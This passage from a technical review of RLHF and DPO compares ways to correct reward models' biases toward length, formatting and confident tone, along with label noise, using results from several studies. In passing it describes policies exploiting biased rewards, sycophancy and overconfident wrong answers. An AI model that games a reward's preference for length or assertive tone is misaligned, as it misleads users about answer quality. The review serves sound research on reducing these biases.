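|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
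| WebGPT | 61.5% → 52.6% | 0.72 → −0.13 | 100 | 230 | – | – |
| Stack Exchange | 70.0% → 61.9% | 0.55 → −0.09 | 203 | 257 | 148 | 57% |
| RLCD | 80.0% → 73.1% | 0.67 → 0.62 | 59 | 94 | 82 | 44% |

Balancing worked best on Stack Exchange. With balancing, the policy's answers were 42% shorter than the ordinary policy's and shorter than before training, and the simulated annotators preferred them. The real difference in length may be larger, because the researchers capped answers at 256 tokens and the ordinary policy almost always reached the cap.

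On RLCD, balancing removed only about a third of the growth in length, and the annotators preferred the policy trained without balancing. The results omit the balanced WebGPT policy. The reward model for that dataset picked the better answer 52.6% of the time, barely above chance, so a policy could learn little from it.

Some of the lost accuracy is unavoidable if the held-out labels also lean toward longer answers, because length then helps to predict them. Balancing also means discarding at least 19% of the Stack Exchange pairs and 26% of the RLCD pairs, given how often the longer answer won. Training on an unbalanced subset of the same size would show how much of the lost accuracy comes from having less data.

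The reward model trained on balanced RLCD data still favored length. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked its confidence on each training pair during training. It had almost no confidence on most pairs. Where it was confident, it was mostly following length: the preferred answer was usually the longer one in pairs it got right and the shorter one in pairs it got badly wrong. The researchers suspect that the model learns to favor length from a small set of easy examples. Balancing evens out the totals but does not ensure that the pairs on each side are equally easy to learn, so a reward model can still learn to favor length if the longer answer is preferred in the easy pairs and the shorter one in the hard pairs.

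Another fix in the same study enlarged the dataset by a quarter with new pairs, each marking an answer to a prompt as better than a random answer to some other prompt. These pairs do not target length, but they lowered the correlation between reward and length on all three datasets without reducing accuracy. On WebGPT, the policy's answers shrank from 230 tokens to 139 with almost no change in win rate. On RLCD, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.43, a much larger drop than balancing achieved, yet the policy's answers grew from 94 tokens to 112. A team that tested only the reward models would therefore have picked the wrong fix for shortening answers on RLCD.

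### Olmo 3: a length filter in a released model

The best-documented length fix in a released model is the one used for Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without first writing out a long chain of reasoning. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a strong bias toward longer answers in the unfiltered preference pairs, with two causes. A GPT model judged some of the pairs, and such judges tend to prefer longer answers. Most of the other pairs compared a large model's answer with a small model's, and large models write more. The chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs, and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the large-versus-small pairs.

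The developers filtered the chat and multi-turn parts of the data so that the two answers in a pair differed by no more than 100 tokens. They did not apply the limit to subjects such as math and code, because longer answers help with reasoning. Unlike balancing, this filter can still leave the chosen answer as the longer one in most pairs, as long as the difference is within the limit. They trained models on data filtered at several cutoffs and picked the final model using informal tests and an analysis of performance against length.

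With the filter, average answer length fell substantially, but scores on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition math problems, rose less during preference training than they did without it. The released 7-billion-parameter model, trained with the filter, went from 65.1% to 79.6% on MATH and from 6.7% to 23.5% on AIME 2024. In the developers' informal tests, the model with shorter answers almost always came out ahead, and they decided that usability mattered more than the lost points.

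Ettinger and colleagues then found that the trade-off disappeared after reinforcement learning, the last stage of training. A model that entered this stage with length control ended up better than one that entered with higher scores but no length control. Its scores also rose more steadily, while the other model showed signs of instability earlier. The researchers suggest that the cap on answer length during this stage may explain the result. The cap was about 8,000 tokens for the smaller model, and a model that makes the same point in fewer tokens has more room left to work on the problem.

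This is good evidence that a length filter can work in a full training pipeline, but it is not a matched comparison. The developers tuned the learning rate and dataset size as well as the cutoff, so the two candidates they used as starting points for reinforcement learning may have differed in more than the filter. One had the best average score, and the other scored slightly lower but did better in informal tests.

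The number of preference pairs also affects scores, independently of length. In tests with different amounts of data, chat scores peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while AIME math scores kept improving beyond that. A filter that leaves fewer pairs could therefore lower math scores for reasons unrelated to length.

### Training only on pairs in which the shorter answer won

A more extreme correction is to keep only the pairs in which the shorter answer won. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model separately on the full UltraFeedback dataset of 61,000 pairs and on two subsets of 27,000 pairs each. The chosen answer was always longer than the rejected one in the first subset and always shorter in the second.

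They trained each version with ordinary DPO and with SamPO, their own variant of it. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks and separately on one of them, IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

| Training pairs | Average, DPO | Average, SamPO | IFEval, DPO | IFEval, SamPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 49.7% | – | 37.2% | – |
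| Chosen answer always longer | 51.0% | 50.8% | 37.9% | 38.0% |
| Chosen answer always shorter | 40.6% | 49.7% | 6.0% | 33.9% |
| Full dataset | 52.0% | 52.8% | 43.8% | 44.1% |

Training with ordinary DPO on the short-answer set left the model scoring nine points lower on average than before preference training, and it almost stopped following instructions. Some IFEval instructions require a long answer, such as one of more than 400 words, and a model that had learned to avoid long answers would fail those. That cannot fully explain the decline, because accuracy on grade-school math problems also fell, from 40.6% to 34.5%.

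The two smaller sets were the same size, so the amount of data does not explain the gap between them. The full dataset was more than twice as large, which may account for its small lead over the long-answer set. The experiment measured accuracy, not answer length, so it cannot show how much shorter the answers became.

Lu and colleagues blame the way DPO adds up its reward. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the reward gap in the DPO loss is a difference between two sums:

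$$\Delta = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T_w} \log \frac{\pi(y_w^t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w^t)} \; - \; \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} \log \frac{\pi(y_l^t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l^t)}$$

$T_w$ and $T_l$ are the numbers of tokens in the chosen and rejected answers, and $y^t$ is the $t$-th token. Each token's probability depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. A longer answer has more terms in its sum.

Suppose training makes every token in both answers about 1% more likely, which adds about 0.01 to each token's log-probability. If the chosen answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100, their total log-probabilities rise by 3 and 1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the reward gap is 0.2 in favor of the chosen answer, although the model has learned nothing about which answer is better. If the lengths are swapped, the gap is −0.2, and the same change raises the loss. Training can then lower the loss by making long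 answers less likely in general, which may be why the short-answer set did so much damage.

SamPO randomly samples as many tokens from each answer as the shorter one contains, and sums over only those tokens. In the example, this makes the gap zero whichever answer is longer. With SamPO, training on the short-answer set did not change the model's average accuracy.

The same arithmetic helps explain why Olmo 3's filter was a comparatively safe data fix. When two answers differ by at most 100 tokens, the spurious gap in the example can't exceed 0.1, and the filter doesn't require the shorter answer to be the preferred one.

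### Rewriting answers to a different length

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) used counterfactual pairs to correct reward models, then trained policies with those models. They started with 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers in two ways.

One kind of rewrite keeps the meaning and changes the length. Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B, and GPT-4o-mini then shortens A to B's length. If the reward model now prefers B, the researchers conclude that A won because of its length, and they add a training pair in which B beats the shortened A. They counted an original pair as biased if more than half of its rewrites reversed the reward model's choice, and 47% of the pairs met that test.

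The other kind of rewrite keeps the length but makes the content worse, for example by removing details, so the original is the preferred answer. These pairs train the reward model to score answers on content when their lengths match. The final set contained 412,286 pairs, split almost evenly between the two kinds.

Kim and colleagues used PPO to train policies from the same 3-billion-parameter SFT model and compared their answers with those of Llama 2 7B Chat on AlpacaEval. Average lengths are the study's own figures (AlpacaEval normally measures length in characters).

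| Policy | Average length | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 2,061 | 25.7% | 17.0% |
| PPO, ordinary reward model | 2,048 | 28.5% | 19.0% |
| PPO, ordinary reward model after counterfactual training | 1,118 | 32.6% | 37.2% |
| PPO, new reward model trained on counterfactual pairs | 1,072 | 30.7% | 36.1% |
| PPO, ODIN reward model | 1,026 | 11.3% | 12.2% |

Counterfactual training of the ordinary reward model shortened the policy's answers by 45%. The plain win rate also rose, from 28.5% to 32.6%. This rise matters more than the larger one in the length-controlled win rate, because the plain win rate isn't adjusted for length and AI judges tend to favor longer answers.

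It would have been hard to predict a better policy from the reward models' scores alone. The best model scored 50.6% on RewardBench, where guessing gives 50%, and 27.6% on RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%. On Arena pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter answer, the ordinary reward model was right 24.9% of the time and the corrected one 49.3%.

The corrected policies wrote answers about half as long as those of the SFT model they started from. The ordinary policy's answers were about as long as the SFT model's, so the correction shortened answers rather than just keeping them from growing. A length-neutral reward model would cause such a drop only if shorter answers tended to be better. The higher win rates suggest that many were, but the reward model may also have learned to penalize length.

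Another weakness is that the researchers replaced the original labels with a reward model's choices. If shortening A removed something important, B might be the better answer for that reason, but the procedure would wrongly attribute its win to length. A separate classifier checked that rewrites kept their meaning, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. In the pairs with worsened content, the losing answer is always the rewritten one, so the reward model could also learn to recognize GPT-4o-mini's editing.

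### Keeping the data and changing the training

ODIN, the method in the last row of the table, leaves the preference data unchanged. It gives the reward model two outputs, so that one can capture length and style while the other captures content. In this test it produced the shortest answers and had by far the lowest win rate, less than half that of the SFT model. Kim and colleagues rebuilt ODIN on their own 3-billion-parameter model so that every method had the same base. The original used a different model with 7 billion parameters, and a rival team's version may not show the method at its best.

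For DPO, the usual approach is to change the loss. Length-regularized DPO (R-DPO) adds a term that depends on the difference in length between the two answers. LD-DPO, which Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, gives less weight to the part of the longer answer that extends past the end of the shorter one. It replaces the probability of an answer with

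$$\hat{\pi}(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{l_p} p_i \; \prod_{i=l_p+1}^{l} p_i^{\,\alpha}$$

where $l$ is the length of the answer, $l_p$ is the length of the shorter answer in the pair, and $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ given everything before it. In the DPO loss, which uses logarithms, each extra token then counts $\alpha$ times as much as an ordinary one. At $\alpha = 1$ this is plain DPO, and at $\alpha = 0$ the extra tokens do not count at all.

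Liu and colleagues justify the change with a calculation. If $X_w$ and $X_l$ are the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, then

$$\left|\frac{\partial L_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial X_w}\right| \Big/ \left|\frac{\partial L_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial X_l}\right| = \frac{X_l}{X_w}$$

Each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1, so long answers have tiny probabilities. When the chosen answer is longer, it is therefore usually much less probable than the rejected one, and some researchers conclude that DPO then concentrates on making it more likely. When the rejected answer is longer, DPO concentrates on suppressing it, which does not guarantee that the model will write the shorter one instead.

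The formula is correct, but the conclusion depends on measuring changes in raw probability. The DPO loss contains logarithms of probabilities, and its two derivatives with respect to those logarithms are always equal in size. Lu and colleagues' explanation, that longer answers contribute more terms, does not have this problem. It also supports the same remedy of lowering $\alpha$, which shrinks the extra terms.

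Liu and colleagues used UltraFeedback to test the methods on six starting models. Each cell below shows the average answer length in tokens on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the length-controlled win rate against a version of GPT-4.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | R-DPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, base | 220 / 6.6% | 266 / 6.7% | 198 / 7.6% | 208 / 10.4% |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | 452 / 23.5% | 487 / 25.5% | 461 / 26.3% | 449 / 28.2% |
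| Llama 3 8B, base | 167 / 8.4% | 235 / 12.6% | 155 / 12.2% | 144 / 16.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 326 / 38.3% | 393 / 40.2% | 318 / 41.1% | 308 / 44.0% |
| Qwen2 7B, base | 173 / 7.6% | 204 / 10.2% | 168 / 8.8% | 155 / 12.1% |
| Qwen2 7B, instruct | 373 / 34.1% | 437 / 35.6% | 365 / 38.9% | 356 / 40.9% |

("Base" models had only a round of SFT by the researchers. The others had already been through their developers' full training.)

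Plain DPO lengthened answers in every row. R-DPO reversed most or all of that growth, but it scored lower than DPO on MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, for five of the six models. LD-DPO shortened answers by 8% to 39% compared with DPO and scored highest on both benchmarks for all six models.

Some of LD-DPO's lead over R-DPO may come from extra tuning. Liu and colleagues tried a range of values of $\alpha$ for LD-DPO, their own method, but report only one setting of the length term for R-DPO.

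On Llama 3 8B Instruct, reducing the weight of extra tokens only in chosen answers shortened the policy's output by 41 tokens, and doing so only in rejected answers shortened it by 42. Doing both shortened it by 85, so correcting only the chosen answers gave about half the full effect.

### Neither approach has a clear lead

Singhal and colleagues tried data fixes and training changes on the same datasets with the same base model, which allows a fairly direct comparison. On Stack Exchange, balancing the data worked far better, cutting answers to 148 tokens with a 57% win rate against ordinary training. The training changes that worked left answers at about 250 tokens, with win rates of 45% and 46%. On WebGPT, adding random pairs to the data gave 139-token answers and rescaling the rewards gave 128-token answers, both with a 49% win rate. On RLCD, balancing the data gave 82-token answers and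 a length penalty gave 72-token answers, both with a 44% win rate.

The training changes were also less reliable. The length penalty worked only on RLCD, and replacing overlong answers during training worked only on WebGPT. In the other cases, the reward did not rise. However, these results come from one small model in 2023, and the study's significance tests account for variation between answers but not between training runs.

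The experiment with short-answer and long-answer sets varied the data and the loss separately. Compared with DPO on the short-answer set, DPO on the long-answer set raised average accuracy by 10.4 points, and SamPO on the short-answer set raised it by 9.1. Making both changes added almost nothing more. Either change alone was enough to prevent the collapse, but neither result is about answer length.

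Comparisons from the teams that invented the methods are harder to trust. On Tulu 2, Lu and colleagues found that SamPO raised the length-controlled win rate from DPO's 15.0% to 17.6% and cut answers from 372 tokens to 339. When Liu and colleagues tested SamPO on their six models, it beat DPO by only 0.6 to 2.1 points and did worse than LD-DPO on all of them. The counterfactual pairs beat ODIN in a study by the people who designed the pairs. The evidence shows that correcting the data and changing the training can both shorten answers, but it does not establish which works better. A developer could combine them.

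### When a shorter answer leaves something out

A longer answer may contain a step of reasoning, a warning or a fact that the reader needs. Leaving that out would make the model worse, but the lower token count would look like progress. Win rates only partly solve this problem, because a judge can like a short answer without noticing what is missing.

Lu and colleagues tested SimPO, a variant of DPO that divides each answer's log-probability by its length and doesn't use a reference model. On a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, SimPO's answers averaged about 15 tokens, compared with 250 for DPO. They still beat the SFT model's answers 79% of the time with GPT-4 as judge. Lu and colleagues read the answers and found that many left out necessary content. In one case, the preferred answer in the data offered to provide some links, and SimPO's entire reply was "Sure!"

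On a summarization task, the judge did notice, and SimPO won only 33% of the time. One of its summaries described a person's dreams as sexual when the original post said they were not.

Testing models on questions with checkable answers can reveal losses that measuring length misses. After SimPO training, Tulu 2's accuracy on grade-school math fell from 40.6% to 29.6%, even though its chat answers grew from 262 to 336 tokens. R-DPO shortened the chat answers to 250 tokens and left math accuracy unchanged. As with SimPO, the length penalty that Lamparth and colleagues tested led to fewer correct answers, in this case on open-ended trivia questions.

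Liu and colleagues tested how far they could reduce the influence of length before answers got worse. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.5 made answers considerably shorter and better. Lowering it further made them only slightly shorter and reduced their quality, because the method then discarded useful differences between the longer and shorter answers in the data. The best setting ranged from 0.3 for Llama 2 13B Chat to 0.6 for Qwen2 7B Instruct, so a correction that suits one model may be too strong for another.

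Olmo 3's filter has the best evidence on this question among the data fixes, because its developers tested math, coding and factual knowledge as well as chat. They found a real loss on math, which they recovered in the next stage of training. For balancing and the counterfactual pairs, the main evidence on the quality of the policies' answers is win rates from AI judges. A more direct test would be to list the points a good answer to each question should contain and count how many remain when the answers get shorter.

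## Do fixes for formatting and confident tone carry over to the model?

Formatting is harder to correct than length. Every answer has a length, but fewer than 2% of answers in common preference datasets contain bold text, so a small number of pairs can determine what a reward model learns about it. Confident tone is even harder to correct because no simple count measures it.

### A few hundred pairs can tilt a reward model

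In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) deliberately introduced a formatting bias and followed it through training. They took pairs from UltraFeedback, deleted all those containing bold text or lists, and added a few in which a formatted answer was preferred to the same answer without the formatting. They tested each reward model on 200 pairs per format that also differed only in formatting. A neutral model would pick the formatted version half the time.

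Without planted pairs, the reward model picked bold text 57.5% of the time and lists 51.0% of the time. When a few hundred planted pairs made up 0.7% of the data, these rates rose to 88.0% and 77.5%. A share of 0.14% was enough to raise the rate for lists to 71.5%.

These few pairs are enough because formatting is the only difference within each one, and after the deletions no other pair contradicts them. The signal in ordinary data is weaker but appears far more often. In the Skywork sample that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, when only one of the two answers was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time.

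### Removing the pairs did not stop the formatting

Zhang and colleagues then used four reward models to steer Llama 3 8B Instruct: one trained without planted pairs, one with bold pairs, one with list pairs and one with both. In best-of-n sampling, all four selected formatted answers more often as the number of candidates grew. With the reward model trained on both kinds of planted pairs, the share of answers containing bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share containing lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

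For DPO, Llama wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst as a training pair. The resulting policies used more bold text when the reward model had learned from the planted bold pairs. The runs differed only in those pairs, so a tiny share of the reward model's data can change how a policy formats its answers.

However, all four policies used more bold text and more lists than Llama had before training, including the one whose reward model had seen no formatted pairs. One possible reason for the increase is that the reward model still slightly preferred bold text, though 57.5% on 200 pairs is only about two standard errors above 50%. Another is that formatted answers were better in other ways. If the most complete of five answers also has a list, a reward model with no preference for lists will still score it highest, and DPO will train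 the policy to produce lists as well as complete answers. Stripping the formatting before scoring would help to separate these explanations.

Deletion can also lower accuracy. The deletion results from Li and colleagues, described earlier, have the same figures as an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who report that deletion removed 57% of all pairs and attribute the lost accuracy to the smaller dataset. Zhang and colleagues got similar neutrality with little or no loss of accuracy by keeping the data and giving the reward model a separate output for formatting, much as ODIN does for length. They did not train a policy with that reward model, so its effect on behavior is unknown.

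In another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, repeated rounds of training made the formatting much worse. They started from an SFT model that rarely used bold text and focused on the reward model with both planted biases. In each round of iterative DPO, the policy writes new answers and the reward model labels them. Iterative and non-iterative DPO used the same total number of prompts.

| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | Length-controlled win rate |
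|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

Part of the reason may be that the researchers replaced the reference model after every round, so the KL penalty kept the policy close to its latest version, not to the original. In the ideal case, the policy after $k$ rounds is

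$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

which means that three rounds have the same effect as one round with a third of the KL weight. If labelers choose the bold answer 51% of the time and the KL weight is 0.1, one round takes an even split to 60% bold and three rounds take it to 77%. A developer who trains in rounds therefore needs a more thorough fix than one who trains once.

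The win rate in the last column also tripled, but it adjusts only for length, so it does not show how much of the gain came from formatting the judge preferred.

### Pairing answers with unrelated prompts

A developer can delete or balance only the features that somebody has noticed. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, tried to correct all features that have nothing to do with the prompt at once, without naming any of them. RRM stands for "robust reward model". Like the random-pair fix described earlier, the method builds new pairs from the existing data:

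1. Take a prompt with its chosen and rejected answers, and draw two other examples at random. These supply four answers to unrelated questions.
2. Pair each of the prompt's own two answers with each of the four borrowed ones. In all eight pairs the prompt's own answer wins, even if it was originally the rejected one.
3. Pair the borrowed answers with one another. This gives six more pairs, each labeled a tie.
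4. Keep the original pair and its label.

Suppose that 30% of chosen answers and 10% of rejected answers contain bold text. In the eight pairs from step 2, half of the winners and half of the losers were originally chosen answers, and the rest were originally rejected. Bold text therefore appears in about 20% of both winners and losers, so it no longer predicts which answer wins. The ties add a further correction because some of them pair a bold answer with a plain one, with a target of 50%.

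This reasoning has a gap. The original pairs still favor bold text, and a flexible reward model could learn to score answers by relevance first, and by formatting only when both are relevant. Nearly all answers are relevant during policy training, so such a model would still reward bold text there. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the method works.

Most of the new pairs are easy, so Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of them and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 20 percentage points. This increased the training set from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. The chosen answer was the longer one about 60% of the time in the original data, but chosen answers were slightly shorter on average than rejected ones in the expanded data.

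Both reward models are based on Gemma 2 9B. On RewardBench, average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The largest gain was on difficult chat pairs, from 51.5% to 65.6%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

To test the effect on policies, the researchers had Gemma write five answers to each prompt. Each reward model picked the best and worst answers, and the researchers used these pairs to train policies with DPO. They also tried best-of-n sampling, in which the reward model picks the best of n answers.

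| Policy | Reward model | Average characters | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Ordinary | 2,416 | 41.1% | 33.5% |
| DPO | RRM | 1,723 | 43.3% | 52.5% |
| DPO | RRM without ties | 1,722 | 43.2% | 51.7% |
| Best of 64 | Ordinary | 2,992 | 57.6% | 40.5% |
| Best of 64 | RRM | 1,770 | 63.0% | 62.8% |

The DPO policy's answers became 29% shorter, but its plain win rate rose by two points and its MT-Bench score rose from 7.27 to 8.31 out of 10. This is strong evidence that a change to a reward model's data can carry over to the policy. It is less clear that the balancing was responsible, because the corrected reward model also trained on more than three times as many examples. Adding the same number of ordinary pairs instead would be a useful control.

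The published comparison of policies measures length but not bold text or lists. In the closest test of another feature, Liu and colleagues put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of a tenth of the chosen answers and trained both kinds of reward model on the altered data. In best-of-n sampling, RRM was less likely to select answers with the phrase. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), a later study of reward hacking, also found the pairing method effective. But there does not appear to be a matched comparison that corrects natural formatting bias in the data and then counts formatting in the trained policy's answers.

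### Raters trust confident answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how tone affects the people who rate answers. The researchers asked several models to write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. One group of crowdworkers rated overall quality, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive each answer was. The researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error.

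Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers were often shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings, although this does not show which influenced the other.

Preference training on such ratings could plausibly make a model sound more certain. Hosking and colleagues found preliminary evidence of this when they compared Llama 2 13B Chat, which had been through RLHF, with Command 52B, which Cohere had fine-tuned on preference scores in a different way. At the same rated quality, Llama's answers were more assertive. But the two models also came from different companies and differed in size and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the ratings.

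Reward models have a similar bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers and tested five reward models. All five scored a blunt wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong one. When the correct answer was the hedged one, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

### Correcting confidence in training

A model can be overconfident in its wording, in the confidence score it states, or in the probability it gives to its own words. Recent research deals mostly with the last two.

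In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five base models and their finished chat versions 22,267 factual questions. They counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers to which the model gave an average probability of at least 95% per token. The base models made between 38 and 104 confident errors, and the chat versions made between 560 and 2,061. The chat format accounted for part of the increase, but most of the chat models they retested without it still made several times as many confident errors as their base models.

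DPO itself may also cause poor calibration, even when the preference labels aren't biased. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared SFT and DPO on the same tasks. For DPO, the chosen answers were the correct answers used in SFT, and the rejected answers were random wrong labels or, for math and trivia, blank. None of these pairs rewarded a confident tone, yet DPO made the model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy, while SFT left the model well calibrated. Blank answers are unusual in preference data, so the effect may be larger or smaller with ordinary pairs.

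The DPO loss helps explain this, because it reaches zero only when the reward gap is infinite. In the earlier example of a 60–40 split, disagreement between labelers gave the gap a finite best value. When every label favors the same response, training can always lower the loss by widening the gap. Two remedies for overconfidence leave the preference data unchanged. Huang and colleagues changed the loss to limit the gap according to how uncertain the model is. In long training runs on Mistral 7B, this produced up to 35.3% fewer confident errors than standard DPO. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that rewarding only correct answers made models the most overconfident, while rewards that also scored their stated confidence left them better calibrated.

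*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) comes closer to a data fix. The model breaks its answer into separate claims and gives each one a confidence score. Another language model corrects the scores and the reasoning behind them, and DPO then trains the first model to prefer the corrected version. Both versions make the same claims, so they form a counterfactual pair for confidence. However, these pairs correct the model's own scores, not the raters' preference for assertive wording.

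No study seems to have made a matched comparison for confident tone. This would mean training two policies on the same pairs, one with the original labels and one with labels corrected for tone, then measuring how often each policy's wrong answers sound certain.

### When one bias replaces another

Biases often occur together. A hedge makes an answer longer and less confident, so training a model to be brief may also teach it to stop hedging.

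The clearest case in a trained policy is the length penalty that Lamparth and colleagues tested. It shortened answers but raised stated confidence and lowered accuracy on trivia questions. Stated confidence also became a worse guide to whether an answer was correct, as the chance that a correct answer received a higher confidence score than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change.

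Sycophancy did not change significantly in that experiment, although it is also related to length. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter on average. A correlation like this shows that a bias could shift from one feature to the other, but not that it will.

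Two biases can also decrease together, as wordiness and sycophancy did in the *BiasReducer* experiment. Neither that experiment nor the one with the length penalty tested a fix to the preference data.

The available evidence on data fixes comes from reward models. Zhang and colleagues tested one before and after other researchers fine-tuned it on data designed to remove several biases, not including formatting. Its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84.0%. Its preference for answers that opened with an affirmative phrase such as "Sure" fell from 59.5% to 30.5%, which means it came to favor answers without one. With 200 pairs per feature, these changes are too large to be sampling noise, but nobody trained policies to see whether the changes carried over.

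Correcting two biases at once may reduce each one less than correcting it alone. When Li and colleagues penalized both length and a planted sycophantic phrase, the reward model improved on both biases compared with standard training, but less on each than when they penalized only that bias. In one setting, accuracy on pairs where the worse answer contained the phrase was 82.6% with standard training, 88.6% with the sycophancy penalty alone and 84.4% with both penalties. They did not report how the length penalty alone affected sycophancy, which would have directly tested whether one bias replaces another.

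Few studies would have detected it if a fix had replaced one bias with another in the trained model. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published fixes and found no measurements of how confident the trained models sounded. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with two different starting models.

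## Do better labels make the trained model more accurate?

In 2023, the data-annotation company Argilla found that some of the worst answers in the UltraFeedback dataset had the highest scores. An AI judge had given each answer a written critique with an overall score, and separate ratings for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. Argilla's staff sorted the chosen answers by overall score and found that many at the top had a score of 10 but a very negative critique. They reported the error to the dataset's developers and narrowed it down to about 2,000 examples, roughly 3% of the data.

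Instead of waiting for a repair, Argilla ignored the overall scores and chose the answer with the highest average of the four ratings, which changed the chosen answer for about half of the prompts. It then trained a model called Notus on the new pairs, using the same starting model and DPO recipe as Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face had trained on the original scores.

| Test | What it measures | Zephyr | Notus |
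|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | Win rate with an AI judge | 90.6% | 91.4% |
| MT-Bench | Score from an AI judge, out of 10 | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| MMLU | Knowledge | 61.1% | 63.0% |
| ARC | Science questions | 62.0% | 64.6% |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 84.4% | 84.8% |
| Winogrande | Common sense | 77.7% | 79.4% |
| GSM8K | Grade-school math | 12.7% | 15.2% |
| DROP | Reading comprehension | 9.7% | 8.9% |
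| TruthfulQA | Resistance to common misconceptions | 57.5% | 54.4% |

Argilla emphasized Notus's gain on AlpacaEval, which measures judged preference. That gain amounts to about seven of the benchmark's 805 prompts and could easily be chance. The evidence for better accuracy is a little stronger, since Notus did better on five of the seven tests with checkable answers. Notus scored lower on TruthfulQA, but UltraFeedback contained prompts from that test, so neither model's result on it is reliable. Without TruthfulQA, Notus's average lead on these tests grows from 0.7 points to 1.4.

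Even if that lead is real, it doesn't show what repairing the faulty scores achieved, because Argilla changed far more labels than the error affected. Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1* leaves open whether the repaired overall scores would work better than the averaged ratings. Averaging also involves a choice of values. As *Helpful or Safe?* points out, when helpfulness and safety conflict, a single chosen-or-rejected label can favor only one of them.

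### Random mistakes do little harm until they are common

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) controlled how many labels were wrong. They defined the better answer as the one that a reward model with 11 billion parameters scored higher. A much smaller model wrote pairs of summaries and chat replies. The researchers labeled the pairs with the reward model, corrupted a share of the labels, and trained the small model on them with DPO. They then measured how often the reward model scored the trained model's answers higher than the SFT model's, and repeated each experiment 5 to 10 times.

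When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, and became harmful only when the labels were completely random.

The formula for the ideal policy predicts this pattern. Suppose that the starting model is equally likely to write a better or a worse answer, and that a share $n$ of the labels wrongly favor the worse one. The odds that the ideal policy writes the better answer are then

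$$\left(\frac{1-n}{n}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Gao and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.5, which squares the ratio of right to wrong labels. With 10% of the labels wrong, the ideal policy writes the better answer 99% of the time. At 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, the figure falls to 94%, 84%, 69% and 50%, with each drop larger than the one before. The exaggeration that turns a slight bias in the labels into a strong bias in the policy therefore also protects the policy from random mistakes, as long as most labels for each kind of answer are right.

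Real datasets probably contain many labeling errors. Gao and colleagues collected published estimates of the error rate, most of which fell between 20% and 40%. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, found that more than a quarter of the human feedback they examined had low or no agreement with a committee of reward models, though the committee may be wrong about some of those labels. If errors were random at rates like these, cleaning the data would still help somewhat. Random errors in 3% of the labels, the share affected in UltraFeedback, would do almost no harm, but the UltraFeedback error was not random because it promoted especially bad answers.

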